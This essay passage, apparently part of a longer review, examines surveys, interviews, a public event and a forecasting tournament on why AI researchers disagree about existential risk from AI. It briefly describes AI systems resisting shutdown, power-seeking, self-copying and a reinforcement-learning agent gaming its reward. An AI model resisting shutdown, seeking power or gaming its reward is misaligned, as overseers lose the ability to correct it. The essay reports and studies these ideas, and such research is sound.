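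Researchers who had already heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument. Of the 55 who accepted it, 30 had not heard of alignment. If the 41% who had heard of alignment is a share of all 97 interviewees, then about 40 had heard of it and 25 of these (roughly 63%) accepted the argument, compared with 30 of the other 57 (53%). Chance could easily produce a ten-point gap between groups of this size.

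The labelling of the answers adds more uncertainty. One person, who had not conducted the interviews, labelled most of the answers. Gates made occasional corrections but did not check everything. The labelling was also not blind, so a labeller who knew that a researcher had heard of alignment might have been more likely to read a rambling answer as agreement. Gates describes the later search for characteristics that predict interest in alignment research as a "messy process".

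Still, unlike in either survey, everyone in the interviews had just heard the argument when they judged it, so prior knowledge should have mattered less than usual, and it did make little difference. Thirty people accepted the argument on what may have been their first proper encounter with it, as we would expect if some researchers are unconcerned simply because nobody has explained the problem to them. Some of the thirty may have agreed only to be polite to the interviewer.

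About 40 interviewees never called the argument valid, even though they had just heard it. Common objections were that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, that companies would test systems before releasing them, and that alignment does not need to be perfect. These people rejected a premise, at least after a short explanation. Accepting the argument was not the same as being concerned about AI, since interviewees were asked whether the reasoning holds. Eleven interviewees said that AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks facing humanity.

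### Two outlooks and seven specialists

Field derived his "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" outlooks from nine statements, for which respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5. He wrote the statements after using a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts. He linked any two statements whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25. The tool outlook included the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and respondents who held it more strongly tended to want AGI sooner and to know less of the safety vocabulary. The agent outlook included the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

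Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints, but his method shows only that certain beliefs tend to go together. Height and weight are also correlated, yet people do not divide into one cluster that is tall and heavy and another that is short and light. Many respondents seem to have held a mixture of the two outlooks. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone could sensibly hold both views if they think that public discussion exaggerates the risks but that engineers should still take precautions.

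The three professions in the survey differed more clearly. The table shows average ratings for six of the statements, in shortened form.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
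| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The first column covers very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people if all 111 stated their profession. But every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths after rounding (1.57 is eleven sevenths, for example), so it seems only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field ran the survey with the fellowship's funding. People from the same programme are likely to have read the same texts and to know the same terms.

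Seven people can have a large influence on a correlation if they are extreme on both measures. Suppose that among everyone else, knowing instrumental convergence was unrelated to calling the risk overstated. Suppose also that the seven specialists scored two points higher than the others on familiarity, and that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3. Since the specialists rated the "overstated" statement about 1.7 points lower than the rest, they alone would produce a correlation of between −0.12 and −0.16 across the whole sample, depending on how many people rated the statement. That is between half and two thirds of the −0.23 that Field found. Field reports average ratings separately for each profession but pools the professions for the correlations, so we do not know how much of the correlation would remain without the specialists.

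The seven safety specialists matter less for the belief that AI can always be switched off. Their average answer was 1.29, which is possible only if none of them agreed with the statement. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight, and four of them agreed. If we remove all seven specialists from this group, four of nineteen agree, or 21%. This is still well below the 41% among people who knew the term less well, though with only nineteen people the difference could just about be chance. Knowledge and this belief are probably connected to some extent outside the safety profession, but the survey is too small to measure the connection.

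The specialists hardly differed from the others on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, even though this is the statement closest to instrumental convergence. They averaged 3.71, compared with about 3.35 for everyone else. The wording may have made some of them less likely to agree, because it says the drives emerge "spontaneously", whereas the argument is that a system would have reasons to stay switched on to achieve whatever goal it already had. The gap was much wider on whether people could turn off a misbehaving system. Many academics and engineers already accept something like the conclusion of the instrumental convergence argument but expect to remain in control. Teaching them the term might not change their minds, because they would still need a reason to think that the off switch will fail.

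### What could produce the difference

Researchers who have read the arguments can be more concerned, as a group, than those who have not, even if reading changes nobody's mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 200 are predisposed to concern, perhaps because they have always worried about remote dangers. Of these 200, 60% read the arguments, compared with 15% of the other 800. Whether or not they read them, 70% of the predisposed researchers are concerned, as are 20% of the others.

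| | Predisposed researchers who are concerned | Other researchers who are concerned | All who are concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the arguments | 84 of 120 | 24 of 120 | 108 of 240 (45%) |
| Did not read them | 56 of 80 | 136 of 680 | 192 of 760 (25%) |

Readers are almost twice as likely as non-readers to be concerned, but within each of the first two columns the share is the same for both groups (70% in the first and 20% in the second). The overall gap exists only because half of the readers were predisposed to concern, compared with about a tenth of the non-readers. The correlation between reading and concern in this example is 0.18, not far below Field's 0.23. A survey that recorded people's predispositions could separate the two effects, but nobody can reliably measure what a researcher would have thought if she had never read anything about AI risk.

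Concern probably does lead people to read about AI risk. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own comparison, people may think a lot about smarter-than-human machines because they are already concerned. Safety researchers are an extreme case, since they are usually concerned before they enter the field and then have to learn the terms for their work.

Alternatively, researchers may hear the argument, find it weak and so never learn the vocabulary. Suppose 1,000 researchers read the same introductory article and it convinces 300 of them. Of the convinced, 60% read on until they know what instrumental convergence and scalable oversight mean, while 10% of the unconvinced do. Of the 250 people who then know the terms, 72% are concerned, compared with 16% of those who do not. A survey like Field's would show that sceptics are unfamiliar with the literature, but their unfamiliarity would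 be a result of their scepticism. Most people stop reading about subjects they find unconvincing. An astronomer, for example, may not know what a trine is because she rejected astrology after reading one chapter.

Gates's figures are compatible with this, since at least a third of the interviewees had heard of AI safety but not of alignment. Some of them may have read a little about the subject and stopped. But "AI safety" also covers ordinary problems such as making image classifiers reliable, so a researcher could know the term in that sense without having heard that advanced systems might resist being switched off. To find out which happened, an interviewer would have to ask what people had read and why they stopped.

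Knowledge and concern could also have a common cause. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to worry about it or to learn the vocabulary. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and the safety researchers differed considerably from the others on this statement and on whether existing methods could produce AGI. Gates and Shermohammed similarly found that interviewees who accepted either argument were quite likely to expect advanced AI at some point. But Gates interviewed these people in early 2022, when 22% of them thought humanity would never develop it. Fewer researchers would probably say so now.

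Expecting AI sooner does not always make researchers more concerned. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, forecasts shortened sharply, but the median estimate of the risk of extinction did not change. In the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved forward another five years, to 2042, and the median risk estimate rose. Expectations about timing may therefore explain part of the link between knowledge and concern, but probably not all of it.

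Career stage may also explain why researchers who know the safety vocabulary are more sympathetic to alignment research. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, which reanalysed public data from AI Impacts, found that researchers with no more than five years of experience tended to be more sympathetic. If younger researchers are also more likely to have met the vocabulary as students, knowledge and sympathy will be correlated even if learning the vocabulary changes nobody's mind.

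The arguments may still have an effect. Some of Gates's interviewees accepted the alignment argument without having heard of the field, which is hard to explain if only predisposed people find it convincing. Field had his respondents read a short text, and Gates contacted interviewees again months later. Both are better ways to look for persuasion than comparing people who already differ.

But unfamiliarity cannot explain all of the scepticism. In Field's sample, about seven of the two dozen respondents who knew the instrumental convergence argument well or fairly well still expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals. Another respondent answered the argument, whether or not they knew its name, by writing that intelligence and autonomy are independent of each other and that today's language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

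The differences are also too small for unfamiliarity to explain much of the disagreement. Suppose, generously, that thinking about the subject caused the entire gap in the AI Impacts survey. If every researcher who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines thought about them a great deal, the share of this group who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would rise from 34% to 41%, using the corrected figures. The other 59% would still give it less than 10%, and researchers would disagree almost as much as before.

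## What happens when people are given the arguments

If researchers are sceptical mainly because nobody has explained the foundational arguments to them, explaining the arguments should make them more concerned. Several studies have tested roughly this, using anything from a five-minute text to eight weeks of debate. People who knew little about the subject often raised their estimates of the risk after an hour-long public event. AI researchers who read a short text hardly changed their answers, and forecasters who debated one another ended almost as far apart as they started. These results are limited evidence because most of the studies had no control group and the only randomised one was very small.

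### Five minutes of reading

Field's survey included an experiment. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and then rated the same statements again. Each passage took less than five minutes to read. In "Of Myths and Moonshine", Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarises the alignment problem. The passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a vivid scenario set in the near future. Bill Joy's is a well-known warning about technological risks that focuses on technologies other than AI. Field used the fourth, a WIRED magazine article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. If Russell's readers became more concerned and the WIRED readers did not, Russell's text would be the likely reason.

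After reading, respondents agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks, and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and the four passages produced similar responses. Field suggests that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive or find it hard to change their beliefs. But the experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

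Of the 111 respondents, 87 continued past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each passage. Suppose that the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.75 points on the five-point scale, a reasonable guess if most people repeat their earlier answer or move by one step. Field would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between Russell's readers and the WIRED readers only if Russell's essay had moved the average rating by about 0.6 points. That is equivalent to six out of ten readers moving a whole step, for example from "agree" to "neutral", and is more than a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated. If the essay had moved one reader in five by a step, which would be impressive for such a short text, Field would have had only about a one in seven chance of detecting it.

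The 24 people who left may also have skewed the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but if sceptics closed the survey because Aschenbrenner's scenario annoyed them, the readers who remained would be more sympathetic than those in the other groups. Respondents had also rated the same nine statements a few minutes earlier, and some may have repeated their answers to be consistent.

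Some readers clearly understood the text and rejected it. When asked what they found implausible, one said that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and that anyone who could predict the future this way would be rich from the stock market. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These objections suggest that some researchers have their own reasons for remaining unconvinced after reading an argument for concern, although a few comments are not enough to show how common this is.

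A larger version of the experiment would be feasible. Under the same assumptions, detecting an effect of 0.2 points would take about 220 readers per passage, or 880 for four passages. If 8% of invitations produced usable answers, as Field's did, this would require some 11,000 invitations. AI Impacts wrote to more researchers than that in 2023, so it could show a short argument to some of its respondents before asking about extinction.

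### An hour in a lecture hall

An audience at Harvard University changed its views more visibly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there in March 2026. He spent 13 minutes summarising the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

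*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports survey results from an event with about 180 attendees, 89 of whom completed surveys both before and after. The surveys asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies develop AI largely without outside interference. Attendees chose one of seven ranges. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved to a higher range and 6 moved to a lower one.

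People in the second survey also reported how much they had heard or read about the arguments before that day. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
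| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The event seems to have affected newcomers most. The ten people who called themselves experts are too few to show that experts become less concerned. Only two of them changed their views. Both became less concerned, which would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to move in either direction. The fact that none became more concerned is slightly more informative, but this would still happen in about 8% of groups of ten if experts were as likely to become more concerned as people who had heard a great deal. These experts also may not be AI researchers, since someone can know the arguments well without being one.

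The study had no control group, but some alternative explanations are still less plausible than others. If people had answered carelessly the second time, about as many would have lowered their estimates as raised them. Social pressure is harder to dismiss. The attendees had spent an hour listening to a confident speaker, in a room where most people already thought the risk was high, and then saw the same question again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates, though the polling was anonymous. If another audience had spent the hour with a sceptic such as LeCun and lowered its estimates by six points, we would conclude that audiences tend to move towards the speaker's view.

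Soares had an interest in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The two authors acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses, including that the audience chose to attend a talk with a provocative title. Such people are probably more open to the argument than a typical engineer. Those who were unimpressed may also have been less likely to complete the second survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the average increase would fall from 6.4 points to 4.4. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so the increase may not have lasted.

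People answered the question about earlier exposure after the talk, which may have exaggerated the difference between newcomers and experts. They may have judged how much they knew beforehand by how much of the talk was new to them, calling themselves newcomers if the arguments were surprising and experts if they had heard them all before. People who changed their minds would then describe themselves as newcomers partly for that reason. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this.

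Before the event, people who knew the arguments well and people who barely knew them gave similar estimates of the risk. Afterwards, the newcomers tended to give higher estimates than the others. They seem to have overshot the level we would expect if they had only been catching up with what the others already knew. Perhaps they had heard a strong case for concern and relatively few of the objections, and would lower their estimates after reading some critics.

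### Conversations with researchers and what they like to read

In a conversation, a sceptic can object and get a reply. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and explained the alignment problem and instrumental convergence to them. Five to six months later, Gates emailed follow-up questions to 86 of them, and 82 replied. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 42 of the 82 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action at work.

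The question did not cover which way their beliefs had changed. Of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid during the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. The difference could be due to chance, but if "a lasting effect" usually meant greater concern, we would expect it to be more common among those who accepted the argument. Some of the unconvinced may have understood better why they disagreed, or found the topic interesting without becoming worried.

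The person asking had also conducted the interview. Telling someone that an hour of their explanations had no effect is awkward, and a researcher who vaguely remembers a pleasant conversation may answer "yes" to be kind. Politeness is probably not the whole explanation, since about half said that their beliefs had not changed and 85% reported no new action. A more basic problem is that few people can say what they would believe today if a particular conversation had never happened. Gates could have invited twice as many researchers, interviewed a random half, and asked all of them the same questions about AI risk six months later. Comparing the two groups would not have depended on anyone's ability to explain their own beliefs.

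Gates also asked some researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Of the 58 whose answers the analysis includes, 24 (41%) said yes. The true share was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to change their minds. If none of the others had changed their minds, it would be 25%. People who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49. Gates reasonably takes this as a sign that the answers were meaningful, although an agreeable person might say yes both times. Seven of the 19 who had said no later reported a lasting effect.

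Actions should be better evidence of concern than vague statements about beliefs, but none of the twelve people who reported a new action had expressed interest during the interview in working on alignment. Seven had said they would not work on it, and Gates had no answer from the other five. Eleven people who had said they might be interested answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new. Gates admits that it is hard to know what the new actions were. An engineer might have added a safety check to a project, or discussed the interview with a colleague, without wanting to change fields.

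Vael Gates and Collin Burns later tested what researchers think of particular introductions to AI safety. In their pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences spent around three and a half hours going through eight introductions, some of them recorded talks. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

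The researchers preferred technical material by people in machine learning. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt came first overall. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Field's respondents rated highest of his four texts, came fifth. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard came seventh, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. Both are popular among people who already worry about AI risk. In written comments, the researchers often asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation, philosophy and appeals to fear.

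These ratings show which texts researchers enjoy and agree with, but Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone became more concerned. Someone can agree with an article because little in it is controversial, and commenters on the LessWrong copy of the study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, raised this objection to the winning posts. One pointed out that Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk and hardly mentions alignment, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Perhaps the researchers disliked that conclusion more than the philosophical style.

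We can't tell whether researchers were reacting to a text's style or its conclusion, because the texts differed in both. Researchers could also see who had written each text, which may have affected their reactions. One commenter suggested swapping the authors' names to find out whether researchers call an argument "speculative" when it comes from someone they do not respect. The order was also fixed, so everyone reached Carlsmith's talk after the pieces by Russell, Sam Bowman and Steinhardt. Gates and Burns could have learned more by giving different researchers different texts and asking them for a probability of catastrophe before and after.

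### Two months of argument between forecasters

The longest exchanges involved people who had already formed different opinions. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI and biological risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better, but superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about the major risks to humanity.

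The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration on AI, a joint project in which people who disagree try to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an exchange in April and May 2023 between eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, and the organisers found them through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

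For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The organisers asked them to look for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates if they happened, preferably by 2030.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
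|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned participants' median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' before the debate and about 170 times afterwards. Most of that change came from the concerned participants' median falling from 25% to 20%, and the debate may not have caused the fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. There was no comparison group that made forecasts without debating, so nobody can tell how much the medians would have moved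 anyway.

This project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse so severe that for a million years the human population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. The AI Impacts question also covers permanent disempowerment. Its respondents could therefore count a future in which AI systems took control for good but left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous, which Rosenberg's forecasters had to exclude. Some of the sceptics might have given higher probabilities on the broader question.

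Rosenberg and colleagues find moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides failed to understand each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. This weakens the explanation that people are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. The sceptics had time to learn the case for concern and could explain it, but their median barely moved. The project shows that some well-informed people remain sceptical after weeks of debate, but it cannot show how common they are, because the organisers chose the sceptics for their strong disagreement with the other group.

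Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to become vastly more capable than people in every area, and thought it would remain hard for even an advanced system to kill everyone. They also thought AI systems were less likely to develop goals that lead to extinction, and expected society to respond more effectively to the danger.

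These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so they put the burden of proof on anyone who predicted human extinction within decades. The concerned participants often started from the history of species. The arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and these participants expected people to be in a similar position once AI became far more intelligent than them. Neither side can show that its starting point is the right one by pointing to a premise the other has overlooked.

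The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and very low human well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. But the groups still disagreed widely about timing. Concerned participants placed most of the probability before 2100, while sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely but centuries away has less reason to change jobs because of it.

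The search for cruxes also shows why the debate was unlikely to end in agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with a concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current 25%, because anyone who expects the evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it already.

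One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, or a similar group would find that a system had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. About 95% of the disagreement would remain, even though both sides considered the question highly relevant. Participants made these forecasts in spring 2023 and might choose different cruxes today.

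The project is still much better evidence about informed disagreement than a survey of people who may never have considered the question. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025, *Risk Analysis*) presents it as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. There were 22 participants, and some of the limits may have been specific to that group. The concerned participants, for instance, mostly came from the same social circle and spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics. People with more moderate views might have found it easier to agree.

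### Why newcomers might move and informed people might not

The simplest explanation is that informed people have already taken the arguments into account. Imagine two researchers who both put the risk at 10%, or odds of one to nine. One has never heard the argument from instrumental convergence. When someone explains it to her, she decides that such a convincing argument is three times as likely to exist if AI is dangerous as if it is not. Her odds become three to nine, and her estimate rises to 25%. The other researcher read the same argument years ago and his 10% already reflects it, so hearing it again should not raise his estimate. On this account, only a new argument or new evidence should change his mind.

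This can explain why informed people keep their estimates, but not why some are near 0.1% and others near 20%. One reason may be that their estimates differed before they met the arguments. Another may be that the foundational arguments leave a lot open. Instrumental convergence gives an AI system a reason to resist being switched off, but we can't infer from it how hard it would be to kill everyone or how quickly governments would react. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, makes a similar point about debates on a popular podcast, separating the dispute over AI risk into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. A newcomer who has just learned one causal premise may not notice how much else the conclusion depends on, while someone who has followed the debate for years probably has an opinion on each premise.

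Informed sceptics are also, by definition, people whom the arguments have failed to persuade. Suppose that 100 researchers hear the case for concern for the first time and it persuades 40 of them. If a second speaker then makes the same argument to the remaining 60, it is unlikely to persuade 40% of them and may persuade almost none. The small changes among the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics are therefore compatible with larger effects on people who have never considered the subject.

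Newcomers may instead change their estimates because they have no settled view and take their cue from the speaker. At Harvard, confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale among those who had heard only a little about the subject, compared with 0.3 points for the audience as a whole. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. But a person who adopts the view of a confident speaker would also feel more certain. If newcomers did this, their estimates should drift back after a few weeks, and listening to an equally fluent sceptic for an hour should lower them.

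The pattern is also uncertain. In Gates's interviews, researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were almost exactly as likely to say they had changed their minds as those who had not heard of them (the correlations were −0.06 and −0.02). Having heard of a field is a weak measure of knowledge, because some people who knew the term may never have encountered the arguments. Still, if people changed their minds mainly because the arguments were new to them, a difference would probably have appeared. Gates thinks the interviews may have had more lasting effects on newcomers, but says it is hard to tell.

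A better experiment would randomly assign people with little knowledge of AI risk to hear the case for concern, the case against it, both, or a talk on another subject. The researchers would ask everyone to estimate the risk immediately afterwards and again six months later. If the arguments themselves persuade people, those who heard both sides should end up more concerned than those who heard neither, and should stay that way. If people mostly follow the speaker, the groups that heard only one side should move in opposite directions and then drift back.

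People who already know both sides are unlikely to change their views much if they hear the arguments again. The sceptics in Rosenberg's project generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said they would raise their estimates of the risk if real systems showed the dangerous behaviour that the theory predicts. Engineers who train and test AI models are among the first to see such behaviour when it occurs.

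## Hands-on machine-learning work and concern

Training and testing AI models does not seem to make people consistently more or less concerned. Researchers in companies and universities give the same typical estimate of extinction risk, findings about seniority conflict, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun drew opposite conclusions from similar experience. But the evidence has a large gap because the available comparisons sort researchers by employer, years in the field, citations or university, none of which shows how much hands-on machine-learning work they do. For example, a professor with thousands of citations may not have trained a model for ten years, while her doctoral students do it every week.

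### What experience could teach

If Jordan is right that engineering experience makes people less worried, it is probably because engineers often see models fail. Models that do well on a test can fail when someone rewords the questions, and one bad setting can ruin an expensive training run. An engineer who has spent a month getting a system to fill in forms reliably may find it hard to imagine the same technology outwitting humanity. She also chooses the loss function, the number that training minimizes, so she may expect to decide what the system aims at. In the 2022 interviews, researchers who rejected the instrumental convergence argument most often objected that designers would choose a loss function that avoids the problem, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine.

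Other engineers may learn from similar work that choosing what to optimise is harder than it sounds. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. OpenAI reported in 2016 that a program it had trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets, because this earned more points than finishing the race. This harmless failure is a small example of the alignment problem. Someone who often sees such failures may find it easy to believe that a far more capable system would fail in the same way with worse results.

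AI researchers in general expect odd behaviour to continue. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 650 of their respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that some would frequently surprise people. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Many researchers therefore expect the kind of behaviour engineers already see on a small scale, but fewer expect the power-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts. Even so, the median answer for power-seeking covered probabilities from 10% to 40%, which is not very reassuring.

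Hands-on work could also make people more concerned by showing them progress early, but it doesn't seem to have given most researchers this early view. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence became only one year earlier, moving from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it became thirteen years earlier. If researchers had expected this progress, the products should not have changed their forecasts so much. Staff at the companies that built the models may have known more, but they were a small part of the sample.

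The shorter forecasts did not raise the median estimate of extinction risk either. An engineer can revise her forecast with each new model and still expect people to be able to shut AI systems down.

### The certainty trough

The same question arises for other technologies. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998) argues that it is too simple to expect the people closest to a technology to be the most confident in it and those who know nothing about it to be fearful.

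His best-known example is the guidance of ballistic missiles. The engineers who build and test a guidance system are fairly uncertain about its accuracy because they know which figures depend on doubtful assumptions. Officials who rely on the figures and are committed to the missile programme see a finished number and tend to trust it. Critics of the programme and supporters of a rival technology are the most doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology therefore dips at the committed officials, and this dip is the "certainty trough".

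In AI, the people who train and test the most capable models would be closest. Engineers who build products with somebody else's model would be one step removed, along with many managers and investors. Researchers committed to a different approach and members of the public who distrust AI companies would be at the far end. The University College London survey fits the outer part of this curve, since the British public was much more likely than researchers to think that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. To test the inner part, we would need to compare people who train the leading models with engineers who only use them, but the large surveys do not separate these groups.

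But uncertainty about a technology is different from concern about it. An official who learns that a missile's accuracy figures are unreliable will think the missile less effective. With AI, the effect of doubt depends on what the person doubts. Someone who has seen a model pass a reasoning test because it had memorised the answers may conclude that the technology is weaker than it looks, and worry less about extinction. A colleague who has seen how little a safety test covers may worry more. Both are less certain than the model's customers, so the trough could exist without showing who is more concerned.

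LeCun is committed to a rival to today's language models, which would put him at the doubtful far end of MacKenzie's curve. He does doubt that these models can reach human-level intelligence, and this makes him less worried about them. A critic who distrusts AI companies' promises about safety may be just as doubtful but much more worried.

It is also hard to decide who counts as close to the technology. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them, and found it hard to separate those who produce knowledge from those who use it. Different groups also build different parts of a climate model. Large AI models are similar. One team may prepare the data, another run the training and a third test the result, and none of them necessarily understands the whole system.

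Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. If this happens in AI too, an outside tester could notice a dangerous tendency before the engineers who trained the system do. How closely someone worked on a system would then be a poor guide to how accurately they judge its risks.

### Sector, seniority, university and subfield

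The table summarises three sets of results on whether concern differs within the profession. The first measures agreement with the foundational arguments, and the other two mostly measure how likely people think a very bad outcome is.

| Comparison | Gates, interviews in early 2022 | AI Impacts, survey in mid-2022 | Grace and colleagues, survey in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and academia | No clear difference | Two summaries of the data conflict | Median risk of extinction 5% in both |
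| Career stage | No clear difference by age | More worry among people with up to five years' experience | No significant effect on forecasts of when powerful AI arrives |
| Citations | Lower average among those who rejected the arguments | No comparison | No significant effect on forecasts of when powerful AI arrives |

#### Industry and academia

Gates's interviews could have missed a large difference between sectors. Of the 97 interviewees, 66 worked only in academia and 21 only in industry. If about half of each group accepted both arguments, the interviews would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least roughly 35 percentage points.

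The 2022 survey had more respondents, but its results by sector are unclear. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* concludes that academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk, while people in industry were significantly more concerned about human inability to control AI. Gates, using the same analysis, describes people in industry as more worried about both losing control and high-level machine intelligence turning out extremely badly. The two accounts may refer to different questions, because the survey also asked about extinction from AI in general, which Gates does not list when comparing sectors.

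Even if both are right, the pattern may be due to chance. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question, and 162 answered the one about control. If a third of the 149 worked in industry, a gap of up to about 17 percentage points between the two sectors in the share who put the chance of extinction at 5% or more would not be statistically significant.

The larger 2023 survey suggests that concern differs little between academia and industry. Grace and colleagues found that both groups gave a median of 5% on the extinction question and a median of 5% to extremely bad long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. People in industry seem a little more hopeful, giving extremely good outcomes a median of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics.

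Groups with equal medians can still differ in how many people gave much higher answers. "Industry" is also a broad category that includes both a data scientist who predicts loan defaults for a bank and someone who trains the largest models at OpenAI. Only the second is likely to see dangerous capabilities before other people do.

#### Career stage

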